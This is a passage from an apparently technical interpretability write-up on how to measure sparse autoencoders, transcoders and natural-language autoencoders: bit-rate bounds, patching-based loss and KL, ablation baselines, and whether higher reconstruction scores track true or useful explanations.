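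This analysis assumes that concepts are perpendicular, are either present or absent, and combine into dictionary directions only as whole concepts. For a monosemantic SAE, the error plus the L0 then equals the average number of concepts present. If five concepts are present on average and the SAE uses three directions on average, the error is two. A direction that stands for two concepts can remove two units of error while adding only one to L0.

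Whether combining two concepts in one direction reduces error depends on how often they occur together, which isn't the same as how strongly they are correlated. Suppose A and B are each present on 60% of tokens, independently of each other, and the SAE has room for only one direction. A direction for B alone misses A on 60% of tokens. A combined direction is exactly right when both are present and off by one concept when only one is, which happens on 48% of tokens. The combined direction is therefore wrong less often, even though A and B are uncorrelated. Small experiments with 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions showed the predicted trade-off.

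However, their "rate" is L0, and the penalty for monosemantic directions may shrink or disappear when measured in bits. If A and B always occur together, using two separate directions instead of one shared direction doubles the L0. But once A has been sent, B needs no further bits, so a code that uses such patterns can have separate directions without becoming longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead add up each direction's entropy, which counts the same information twice.

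Both papers give reasons not to minimize L0 at a fixed error. According to Ayonrinde and colleagues, very sparse SAEs need dictionaries so large that specifying the active directions takes many bits. According to Mencattini and colleagues, training a narrow SAE with few active directions favors merging concepts that often appear together. Neither paper gives a best width or L0 for language models. Researchers can find the best values for a particular model, layer and error by comparing description lengths, but only after training enough SAEs to compare.

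### The cost of an NLA's text

An NLA's description might have 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an arbitrary sequence of that length would take about 8,600 bits to send, but English is predictable, so a good compressor would need far fewer. Even the compressed length overstates how much the text reveals about the activation. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so it can describe the same activation in many ways, and some of the bits only encode which wording it chose.

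The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the activation x and the text t. It lies between two limits:

R(D) ≤ I(x; t) ≤ average of KL( q(t | x) ‖ r(t) )

The left side is the true rate-distortion function, R(D), at the NLA's own error. The reconstructor sees only the text, so the reconstruction can't contain more information about the activation than the text does. By the definition of R(D), the reconstruction contains at least R(D) bits of that information. The Gaussian figure can't replace R(D) here because it is an upper bound on R(D).

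On the right, q(t | x) is the probability that the verbalizer produces text t for activation x, and r(t) is the probability of t under a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the activation. The KL divergence is the average of log₂ [ q(t | x) / r(t) ] over texts that the verbalizer samples. If r were the verbalizer's distribution of texts averaged over all activations, the right-hand side would equal the mutual information. Any other r makes the right-hand side larger by the KL divergence between that averaged distribution and r.

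This upper limit can be computed in practice by sampling a description for each of many activations, adding up the log probabilities of its tokens under the verbalizer, subtracting the corresponding sum under r, and averaging the results. If descriptions have an average log₂ probability of −600 under the verbalizer and −1,000 under r, sending the exact words of a description takes about 1,000 bits on average, but 600 of those reflect random choices of wording. The text therefore carries at most 400 bits about the activation on average.

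A good choice for r is a language model fine-tuned on the verbalizer's descriptions without access to the activations. It would learn the standard format and stock phrases, so those would add little to the estimate. The KL penalty in NLA training can't be used instead, because it compares the verbalizer with an earlier version of itself that also receives the activation. That penalty could be close to zero even if the text carried hundreds of bits. No published NLA evaluation appears to report the upper limit.

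If this upper limit were below the Gaussian figure for the same activations and score, the NLA would have found structure that the covariance doesn't capture. If it were higher, r might be a poor match, or the text might contain information about the activation that the reconstructor doesn't use.

An experiment with several NLAs for Qwen3-8B shows that much of the text is unnecessary for the score. During reinforcement learning, the researcher penalized length by subtracting the number of tokens times a constant from the reward. With a constant of 0.001, descriptions were 28% shorter than without a penalty and FVE was practically unchanged (0.007 higher). With 0.002, they were about 40% shorter and FVE was 0.015 lower. Larger penalties pushed FVE below its level after the warm start. At 0.03, the descriptions were usually a few words that repeated the end of the input, or only its last token,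 and some were empty.

By mistake, the reconstructor didn't learn during the reinforcement-learning stage of these runs. Repeating two of them with the mistake fixed gave similar results. Each run lasted 250 steps, and at the two smallest penalties the descriptions were still getting shorter at the end, so longer training might shorten them further.

A 28% cut in tokens doesn't mean a 28% cut in information, because some of the savings came from terser wording, which puts more bits into each token. Other deleted passages may have been predictable filler that carried few bits, or claims that were false or irrelevant to the reconstruction. Measuring the KL limit before and after the penalty would help separate these cases. If the limit stayed the same, the verbalizer probably expressed the same information in fewer words. If it fell while FVE didn't, the longer descriptions probably carried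 information about the activation that didn't affect the squared error.

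## Converting the score into lost prediction quality

Equivalent rank and bits depend only on the activations and their reconstructions, not on how the model uses the activations. To account for that, researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

### Running the model on reconstructions

The researcher first runs the model normally on held-out text and records its next-token probabilities at every position. In a second run on the same text, the researcher replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and the later layers compute from those. This replacement is called patching. Comparing the two runs gives two measures of the damage to the model's predictions.

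One is the rise in loss, where the loss (or cross-entropy) is the average negative log probability of the actual next token. The other is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions:

KL = sum over all tokens v of p(v) · ln [ p(v) / p̂(v) ]

Here p(v) is the probability that the original model gives to token v, and p̂(v) is the probability after patching. KL is zero only if every probability stays the same.

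The rise in loss depends only on the probabilities the two models give to the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to "mat", "sofa" and "roof", and the patched model gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the next token is "mat", the loss does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers KL for this reason. A commenter on that post was less sure, because changes among the wrong tokens could be noise that doesn't need explaining, but agreed that cases where the model is confidently wrong might matter.

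If the text followed the original model's probabilities exactly, the average rise in loss would equal the average KL. Real text doesn't, so the loss can fall while KL rises. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports such a case. With 64 active directions, its SAE has a normalized squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a TopK SAE, and about 4.5 times the KL. Yet the model predicts the correct token better with these reconstructions than with its own activations. The paper attributes this to the SAE dropping parts of the activation that don't help prediction, which sharpens the model's output. That could be useful, but the high KL is still a drawback for explaining what the original model computes, because the reconstructions change the model's output.

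### Loss recovered and its baselines

A rise in loss of 0.2 is hard to judge on its own. Loss recovered compares it with the rise from deleting the activation:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_patched − L_clean) / (L_baseline − L_clean)

L_clean is the model's normal loss, L_patched is its loss when the reconstructions replace the activations, and L_baseline is its loss when an uninformative vector replaces them. That vector is usually all zeros (zero ablation) or the average activation (mean ablation), and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose the normal loss is 3, mean ablation raises it to 7, and zero ablation raises it to 13.

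| What replaces the activation | Loss | Loss recovered, zero baseline | Loss recovered, mean baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A good reconstruction | 3.2 | 98% | 95% |
| A poor reconstruction | 4.0 | 90% | 75% |
| The average activation | 7.0 | 60% | 0% |
| The zero vector | 13.0 | 0% | −150% |

With the zero baseline, a method that returned the same vector for every token would score 60%. Computing FVE without subtracting the mean causes the same problem. In this example, switching from the zero baseline to the mean baseline multiplies the unrecovered share by 10/4, or 2.5. In general, the factor is the rise in loss from zero ablation divided by the rise from mean ablation, so a reader can convert between the baselines only if a paper reports both rises.

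Zero ablation severely damages the residual stream because it erases everything the model has computed about the token so far, and the later layers were never trained on zero vectors. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prefers mean ablation as a stricter baseline. The average activation already supplies what tokens have in common, so the score measures only how well the SAE recovers what is specific to each token.

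Recent papers still differ in the type of ablation they use. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses zero ablation, while Ognev and colleagues use mean ablation. A score of 0.95 in one paper could therefore be a worse result than 0.90 in the other.

Even the mean baseline can be too easy to beat where massive activations occur. Delisle and Tan found that replacing only the first principal component of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations with its average raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4. If full mean ablation gave the same loss, their standard SAE would recover 98.0% of the increase and the bypass version 98.9%, even though bypass cut the loss added by the SAE by 44%. Using a separate average for each token position would make the baseline stricter in models where the first component depends mainly on position. The three losses are more informative than the ratio, whichever baseline is used.

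### Why the loss can disagree with FVE

Let e be the reconstruction error, the difference between the reconstruction and the original activation. For small errors, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe, with F = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

J describes how each of the model's output scores changes with each entry of the activation, and the middle factor describes how those changes affect the probabilities p. F combines the two to measure the model's sensitivity to errors in every direction. The approximation of KL has no term proportional to e because KL is at its minimum when the error is zero. The loss does have such a term, which can be positive or negative for any one token.

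The formula is easier to compare with FVE if the principal components don't interact in F and sensitivity is unrelated to the size of the error. If sᵢ is the average sensitivity along component i, and Dᵢ is the mean squared error along it, then

average KL ≈ ½ (s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + …)

FVU = (D₁ + D₂ + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

FVU weights squared error equally in every direction, while KL weights it by sensitivity. Losing a whole component adds λᵢ to the numerator of FVU but ½sᵢλᵢ to KL. Losing a component with little variance can therefore increase KL more than losing one with a lot.

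An extreme case has only two directions. Suppose each activation is a pair of uncorrelated numbers (a, b), both with a mean of zero. The number a has a variance of 99, and the rest of the model ignores it. The number b is either 1 or −1, equally often, and the model uses it to choose between "yes" and "no":

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−4b))

In this formula, e is the base of the natural logarithm. The model gives "yes" a probability of 98.2% when b is 1 and 1.8% when b is −1. Suppose these probabilities are also correct for the text.

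| Code | FVE | Loss | Loss recovered, mean baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps both numbers | 100% | 0.09 | 100% |
| Keeps a, replaces b with its average | 99% | 0.69 | 0% |
| Keeps b, replaces a with its average | 1% | 0.09 | 100% |

The code with an FVE of 99% makes the model assign equal probability to "yes" and "no", as mean ablation does, while the code with an FVE of 1% preserves every prediction.

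This example also shows that the approximation is accurate only for small errors. If the reconstruction of b is off by 0.1 toward zero, the formula gives a KL of 0.0014, close to the true value of 0.0016. If the code loses b completely, the formula gives 0.14, but the true value is 0.60. An FVE of 0.7 leaves too much error for the approximation, so researchers have to measure the damage by patching instead of calculating it from F.

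### How closely the two agree in practice

FVE is a good guide to loss when SAEs differ only in size. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues found that both KL and the rise in loss follow a power law in squared error if the number of active directions stays fixed. The relationship changes with the type of SAE. For the same squared error, TopK SAEs damage GPT-2's predictions less than the other types tested. The relationship can also stop holding when researchers change the number of active directions after training.

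Ognev and colleagues measured FVE, loss recovered and KL for several ways of sharing one dictionary between models. Their three baselines are USAE, a crosscoder and SPARC. In USAE, one randomly chosen model encodes each training batch and all the models decode it. The crosscoder trains a single sparse code on all the models' activations together. SPARC's FVE here uses the true length of each activation.

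| Model | Method | FVE | Loss recovered | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.503 |
| Qwen3 | Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.942 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.2 | USAE | 0.743 | 0.885 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3.2 | Crosscoder | 0.690 | 0.919 | 0.570 |
| Gemma-3 | SPARC | 0.251 | 0.325 | 4.501 |
| Gemma-3 | Crosscoder | 0.233 | 0.729 | 1.860 |

On Qwen3 and Llama-3.2, the crosscoder explains less variance than USAE but preserves predictions better. On Gemma-3, the crosscoder and SPARC have nearly the same FVE, but SPARC's KL is more than twice as high. Still, on average, dedicated SAEs score best on all three measures and SharedSAE second best, so FVE agrees with the other two measures on the top two methods.

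Differences in loss recovered look small near 100%, as they do with FVE. On Qwen3, dedicated SAEs recover 97.4% and SharedSAE recovers 95.8%. The KL divergence is 0.186 for the dedicated SAEs and 0.309 for SharedSAE, so SharedSAE changes the predictions 66% more by that measure.

Researchers who care most about prediction quality can train for it directly. End-to-end SAEs minimize the KL divergence caused by patching in the reconstruction, rather than the reconstruction's squared error. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that these SAEs tend to have high squared error and low KL. A low KL shows that the reconstruction contains enough for the model to make similar predictions, but the patched model may compute them differently in its later layers. One variant therefore also penalizes errors in the activations of those layers.

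### Equivalent training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed another way to interpret the loss, which is to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model as good as the patched one. Developers can estimate this because language models get predictably better with more training compute.

Their largest SAE had 16 million directions and was trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On the usual scale, where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. The unrecovered 1.8% therefore corresponds to a 90% reduction in pretraining compute.

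A simple scaling law shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the loss after training with compute C is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−0.05)

where E is the lowest loss any amount of compute could reach, and the second term is the reducible loss. Cutting compute to a tenth multiplies the reducible loss by 10^0.05, or 1.122. If the reducible loss is 1, the total rises by only 0.122. If zero ablation raises the loss by 6.8, a rise of 0.122 leaves 98.2% recovered. These inputs are invented, but they show how a small rise in loss can correspond to a large loss of compute.

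The conversion also depends on how good the model already is. If the reducible loss were 0.5 instead of 1, the same rise of 0.122 would be equivalent to keeping about 1.3% of the compute. A given rise in loss is therefore more serious for a better model, and the loss recovered score doesn't reflect this.

This unit requires a scaling law for the model's own family, which outside researchers often lack. It also matches models only on average loss. A large model with a damaged layer may fail on different tokens from a small model with the same loss, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that patched GPT-4 had the abilities of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Newer work mostly uses other measures. Ognev and colleagues report loss recovered and KL, Brzozowski and Chung report loss recovered, and Delisle and Tan report the raw increase in loss.

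### Whether SAE errors are worse than random errors

FVE doesn't capture everything that matters, because an SAE's errors can damage a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 with 2 million tokens of text, comparing the SAE's reconstruction of each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original. The SAE's reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence, depending on the layer, and raised the loss two to four times as much. For SAEs trained on attention outputs instead of the residual stream, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

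Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations. The damage was higher across the whole distribution of tokens, so a few outliers didn't cause the difference. Correcting for the SAE's tendency to return vectors that are too short didn't remove the difference. To check whether small errors built up across a passage, Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, the 32nd, in each of 16,000 passages. The SAE still caused more than twice the KL of the random error at that token, and a gap remained at the following tokens.

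The choice of random errors mattered because a random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction that the model uses. Suppose the model is equally sensitive to 100 of the 768 directions. A random error puts 13% of its squared length into those directions. If an SAE's errors put 50% there, they would cause 3.8 times as much damage by the quadratic formula. That is within Gurnee's range, and an SAE could reach it without any special defect, because activations and reconstruction errors both vary more in some directions than in others.

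Lee and Heimersheim built a baseline that accounts for this. They generated pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between the vectors in each pair as the direction of the error. An earlier baseline moved each activation toward a random vector. That direction includes the negative of the original activation, so moving along it partly removes the original activation, which is especially damaging.

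The new baseline's average KL was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, the two were nearly the same for SAEs with various L0 values. Using differences between pairs of real activations gave almost the same result as using the artificial pairs, so the covariance seems to account for most of the effect. But the match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

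Their result mainly changes how to interpret Gurnee's measurement. SAE errors do affect predictions more than evenly spread noise of the same size, so anyone who uses such noise to convert an FVE into an expected loss will underestimate the damage. But there is little evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful compared with other vectors that have the same covariance as activations. There is also little sign that the SAEs keep the parts of the activation that the model needs most and discard the rest. If they did, their errors should do less damage than the covariance-matched baseline, as those of end-to-end SAEs do for small errors.

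In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark used a linear map to predict each SAE's error from the original activation. Their data were about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. Depending on the SAE, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of its variance.

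If an SAE completely ignored a group of directions, its error would be the activation's component in those directions, which is an exact linear function of the activation. The high predictability of SAE errors therefore suggests that SAEs fail to learn whole regions of the space. It may also help explain why Lee and Heimersheim's baseline works, since errors of this kind share part of the activations' covariance.

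The rest of the error, the nonlinear part, is harder to remove. At the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts, 59% of the nonlinear part's variance was left unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. A better method of choosing the active directions reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

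Engels and colleagues separately added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstructions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the lost prediction quality each restored. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, with the linear part perhaps slightly more important. So a wider dictionary can raise FVE and reduce the loss for a while, but the nonlinear part would continue to damage predictions unless researchers also change the method.

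### Replacing many layers with transcoders

For a single transcoder, patching replaces the MLP's output and leaves the incoming residual stream intact. Deleting one MLP's output usually raises the loss far less than deleting the whole residual stream, so the baseline also differs. If a patch raises the loss by 0.05, and deleting the MLP's output would raise it by 0.2, the transcoder recovers 75%. If zero ablation of the residual stream raised the loss by 10, an SAE there that caused the same 0.05 rise would recover 99.5%. Scores for the two kinds of method therefore aren't comparable, even when both use zero ablation.

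Researchers who trace computations through a model often replace the MLP at every layer with a transcoder and call the result a replacement model. Each transcoder adds an error to the residual stream. Suppose a model has 26 layers, each transcoder adds an error of length 1, and the errors reach the end unchanged.

- If the errors are at right angles to each other, their total length is √26, or 5.1.
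- If they all point the same way, the total length is 26.
- If they point the same way and each layer also stretches the error it receives by 10%, the total length is 109.

The squared error ranges from 26 to almost 12,000, even though each transcoder would have the same FVE when tested separately. Each transcoder was also trained on the original model's activations. In the replacement model, its inputs already contain errors, so its own error may grow.

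Results for SAEs suggest that errors at different layers are not independent. The best predictor Gurnee found of unusually high damage on a token was high damage on the same token at other layers. Engels and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the model could predict up to about 10% of the error at layer 20. Researchers therefore have to measure the damage from a full replacement by running the model with all the transcoders in place, rather than by adding up results from separate layers.

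Circuit analyses often avoid the problem by adding error terms, which restore whatever the sparse codes missed on a given prompt. With every error term in place, the output matches the original exactly, so the loss doesn't rise however good or bad the transcoders are. The useful measurement is the loss without the error terms. Engels and colleagues describe the error terms in current circuit analysis as large. These terms make the analysis harder to interpret because part of the computation passes through unexplained vectors.

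Another check is to change something in the replacement model's explanation and see whether the original model responds as predicted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses an example from Anthropic in which Claude Haiku 3.5 has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The explanation came from a cross-layer transcoder, whose directions can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. It showed a "Texas" direction becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced that direction with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento".

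The intervention is better evidence for that step than a low overall loss, because two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every test and therefore have the same loss. The intervention tests a particular claim about the mechanism, although the directions it changes still come from the transcoder. It covers only one step on one prompt, so we still need the loss to measure how much of the model's behavior the replacement captures overall.

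### Patching the output of an NLA

No published work appears to report the loss or KL divergence of a model running on an NLA's reconstructions. Three practical problems make these harder to measure for an NLA than for an SAE.

The first is length, since an NLA reconstructs only an activation's direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rescale the reconstruction to the original activation's length when they patch. A fair test would also repeat the patch with one typical length for all tokens, to show how much of the result depends on the original length, which the text didn't supply.

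The second problem is the amount of text required. At about 500 tokens per description, repeating Gurnee's main experiment on 2 million tokens would take about a billion tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. To reduce the amount of text, Bazzani and Mossing train a version that can describe the average of up to 256 neighboring activations. This helps with reading long transcripts but not much with patching, because the reconstruction of an average lacks the differences between the tokens.

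A design based on Gurnee's single-token experiment would use fewer tokens. Describing one activation in each of 16,000 passages would take about 8 million tokens, and the KL divergence over the next few tokens would still measure how the reconstruction affects predictions.

A third difficulty comes from training on squared error. If a description leaves several activations possible, the best reconstruction is their average, which may be unlike any activation the model produces. In the two-direction example, a description that didn't reveal b would give a reconstruction with b = 0, a value that never occurs. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that two descriptions can imply different sets of possible activations but have the same average and the same best possible reward. For instance, "b is either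 1 or −1" and "b follows a bell curve with variance 1" both lead to a reconstruction of 0 and an expected squared error of 1. They propose training on the distribution of possible activations instead of a single reconstruction.

The closest thing to a patching result for NLAs is an experiment on rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, made related edits such as "carrots" to "cheese", and reconstructed an activation from the edited text.

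Replacing the original activation with this reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same kind of patch worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. A gentler intervention had some success on Opus 4.6. The researchers reconstructed both the original and the edited descriptions, then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation instead of replacing it. At sufficient strength, this stopped the model from ending the line with "rabbit". Fewer than 80% of completions ended with "mouse" or "house", because some became partly incoherent.

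The difference between two reconstructions can be useful even when neither is accurate, because any error they share cancels out. Success with this method therefore doesn't show that the model could run on the reconstructions themselves. The failed patch is also hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because the plan matters most at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or was reconstructed imperfectly. Patching one layer also leaves the earlier layers' activations at that position unchanged, and later tokens can still get information about the rabbit from those activations.

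For the same reason, patching a single token may cause little damage even if the reconstruction is poor. A loss measurement for an NLA should therefore include a baseline that patches the same token and layer with the average direction, scaled to the original activation's length. If the average direction caused a KL of 0.05 and the NLA's reconstruction caused 0.04, the NLA would have prevented only 20% of the damage, although 0.04 looks small. Adding a covariance-matched random error of the same size as the NLA's error to the original activation would show whether the NLA's text preserves the information the model uses any better than its FVE implies.

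## Whether a higher score means a truer or more useful explanation

Equivalent rank, bits and loss don't show whether an SAE's directions match the concepts a model represents, or whether an NLA's sentences are true. To check that, researchers need evidence from outside the reconstruction, such as artificial data with known parts, the model's input text, or a task with known answers. On these checks, early gains in FVE usually accompany better explanations, but later gains often don't.

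### Known features and random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained SAEs of four designs, all with the correct dictionary size and L0, and looked for the closest match to each true direction in the trained dictionary.

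In the more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so this data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK differs from TopK mainly in limiting the number of active directions across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. On the same data, it explained about 67% of the variance and closely matched 3 of the 3,200 directions.

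The SAEs recovered the most common directions and missed the rest, as expected from FVE's weighting. A direction that appears twice as often contributes about twice as much variance but still counts as one direction. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of directions contribute a little over half of the variance.

Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In the "frozen decoder" version, the dictionary stays at its random starting values and only the encoder is trained. In the "frozen encoder" version, the dictionary is trained and the encoder stays at its random starting values, except for its activation thresholds, which are also trained. In the "soft-frozen" version, each dictionary direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random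 starting point.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active directions, a fully trained SAE had an FVE of 0.85. The soft-frozen version reached 0.79, the frozen encoder 0.60 and the frozen decoder 0.58. On other measures, the soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as the trained ones. For example, when a language model used a direction's label to predict which passages would activate that direction, its accuracy was 88% for soft-frozen SAEs and 90% for a trained SAE.

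Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current evaluations can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This leaves a lot of room for learning. The fully random frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and FVE does distinguish it from the trained SAE, since it leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained. Classification with a single direction distinguishes them less well. With 225 active directions, the frozen-decoder and trained BatchTopK SAEs both scored 0.70.

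### When the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

A correct dictionary can have a lower FVE than an incorrect one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 perpendicular directions, with about 11 present at a time and some tending to occur together. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true directions, but one with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures of them. The mixtures had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary limited to the same L0.

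Squared error also favors partial mixtures of concepts, for the same reason that Mencattini and colleagues give for merged concepts. Suppose that concept B is present in 80% of the activations that contain concept A, that the two have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the SAE can use only one direction at a time. If it uses A's direction, it misses B 80% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.8. If it uses A plus 0.8 times B, the error is 0.04 when B is present and 0.64 when it isn't, for an average of 0.16. The mixture has the lower error because it is the average of all activations that contain A. But the SAE's direction for A then includes some of B even when B is absent.

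Concepts that rarely occur together cause the opposite problem. In an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the direction for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter direction.

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting FVE against L0, and such a plot would have led them to reject the true dictionary at any L0 below 11. Setting L0 too high also produced mixtures. FVE can't identify the right setting because it generally rises with L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking how strongly the directions that should be inactive overlap with typical activations. In the artificial data, this overlap was smallest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and small groups of directions identified labeled concepts best when L0 was also near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The real models' true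 L0 is unknown, so this agreement is only indirect evidence that 200 is about right.

SAEBench shows a similar mismatch on real activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts in nested dictionaries, reconstruct activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. However, they are the best at separating concepts at the L0 values people normally use.

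Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 directions generally improved reconstruction but made most designs worse at isolating concepts. One cause is feature absorption. For example, a direction for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words but inactive on the rest, because more specific directions are active on those words instead.

Karvonen and colleagues measured reconstruction here by loss recovered, so replacing FVE with lost prediction quality would not remove the mismatch. However, the results depend on the model, as Matryoshka's advantage at removing an unwanted concept from a classifier did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

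### Usefulness and accuracy as NLAs train

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should encode. Within each training run, task scores rose with FVE, though some gains were small. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

Across different models, however, ranking the three NLAs by FVE would put the most informative one last. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE throughout, ending at about 0.61, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. This isn't evidence that a lower FVE helps, because the training budgets also differed. A more capable model may also write better descriptions, or its activations may make the tasks easier.

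These tasks measure whether a description is informative, but an informative description can still contain many false statements. Lek and colleagues measured informativeness and accuracy separately when they repeated the NLA training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A language model judged each description by answering questions from the description alone, checking each claim against the source text, and counting writing defects such as contradictions and unfinished sentences.

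The first measure tested whether descriptions contained more than the general topic. It used pairs of similar texts that gave different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" for the question of who lent the book. The score was the difference between the log probability that the judge gave to the right answer when shown the matching text's description and when shown the other text's description. This difference rose from about 0.6–1.1 at the start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps. Most of the increase came from the other text's description becoming more misleading, while the matching description became only a little more helpful. This would be expected if the descriptions were stating more specific details.

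Accuracy and writing got worse over the same period. Lek and colleagues built a "confabulation index" from the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects, each measured relative to its starting value. The index's correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

These correlations don't establish causation, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated. The index also changed mainly because the writing got worse. Writing defects increased by at least three-quarters, while the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, or about a sixth, from a starting level near 70% or higher. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the Claude NLAs, whose rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while their writing declined. Claims did not become more accurate as FVE rose in either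 case.

Of the claims it could assess from the four openly released NLAs, the judge found 76 to 93% unsupported or contradicted, but it still answered classification questions from the NLAs' descriptions with 79 to 86% accuracy. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's general theme were right about 64% of the time, compared with 24% for specific details, so a reader can often learn the subject from a description that gets the details wrong.

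Bazzani and Mossing found descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations similarly useful. They asked the model to guess a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written and an essayist's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions than when it read the text, so the descriptions revealed information that the model had encoded but could not easily report.

More training did not always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 NLAs, three for each of four training recipes, over 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word a model had been trained to hide or a concept the researchers had injected, but they got worse at identifying a book's period and the technique behind a math answer, even though reconstruction was still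 improving.

One explanation is that a description has limited space, and training fills it with whatever lowers the reconstruction error most. An auditor may care a great deal about the method the model used to solve a problem, even though describing it may barely lower the squared error. The scores for the blogger's age and for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer also stayed flat after the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little more information about either.

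The choice of reward can also change how well the explanations are written without changing FVE. The reward for training the Claude NLAs used a logarithm of the reconstruction error. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the logarithm in informal tests, writing and coherence were much better at the same FVE, but training was slower and scores on one task were slightly lower.

### High scores from false or empty text

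An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B shows how weak the link between FVE and truth can be. The researchers had Claude write implausible descriptions for the warm start, then trained an NLA as usual. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked both NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts. It judged 99.3% of the claims implausible for the NLA with the implausible warm start, and 92.4% for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's rate had been 79% before reinforcement learning.

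When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, the NLA stopped producing it within 100 steps. The sentence was useless because text that is the same for every activation can't help to tell activations apart. False statements can still help if they vary with the activation, because the reconstructor can learn which activations they go with.

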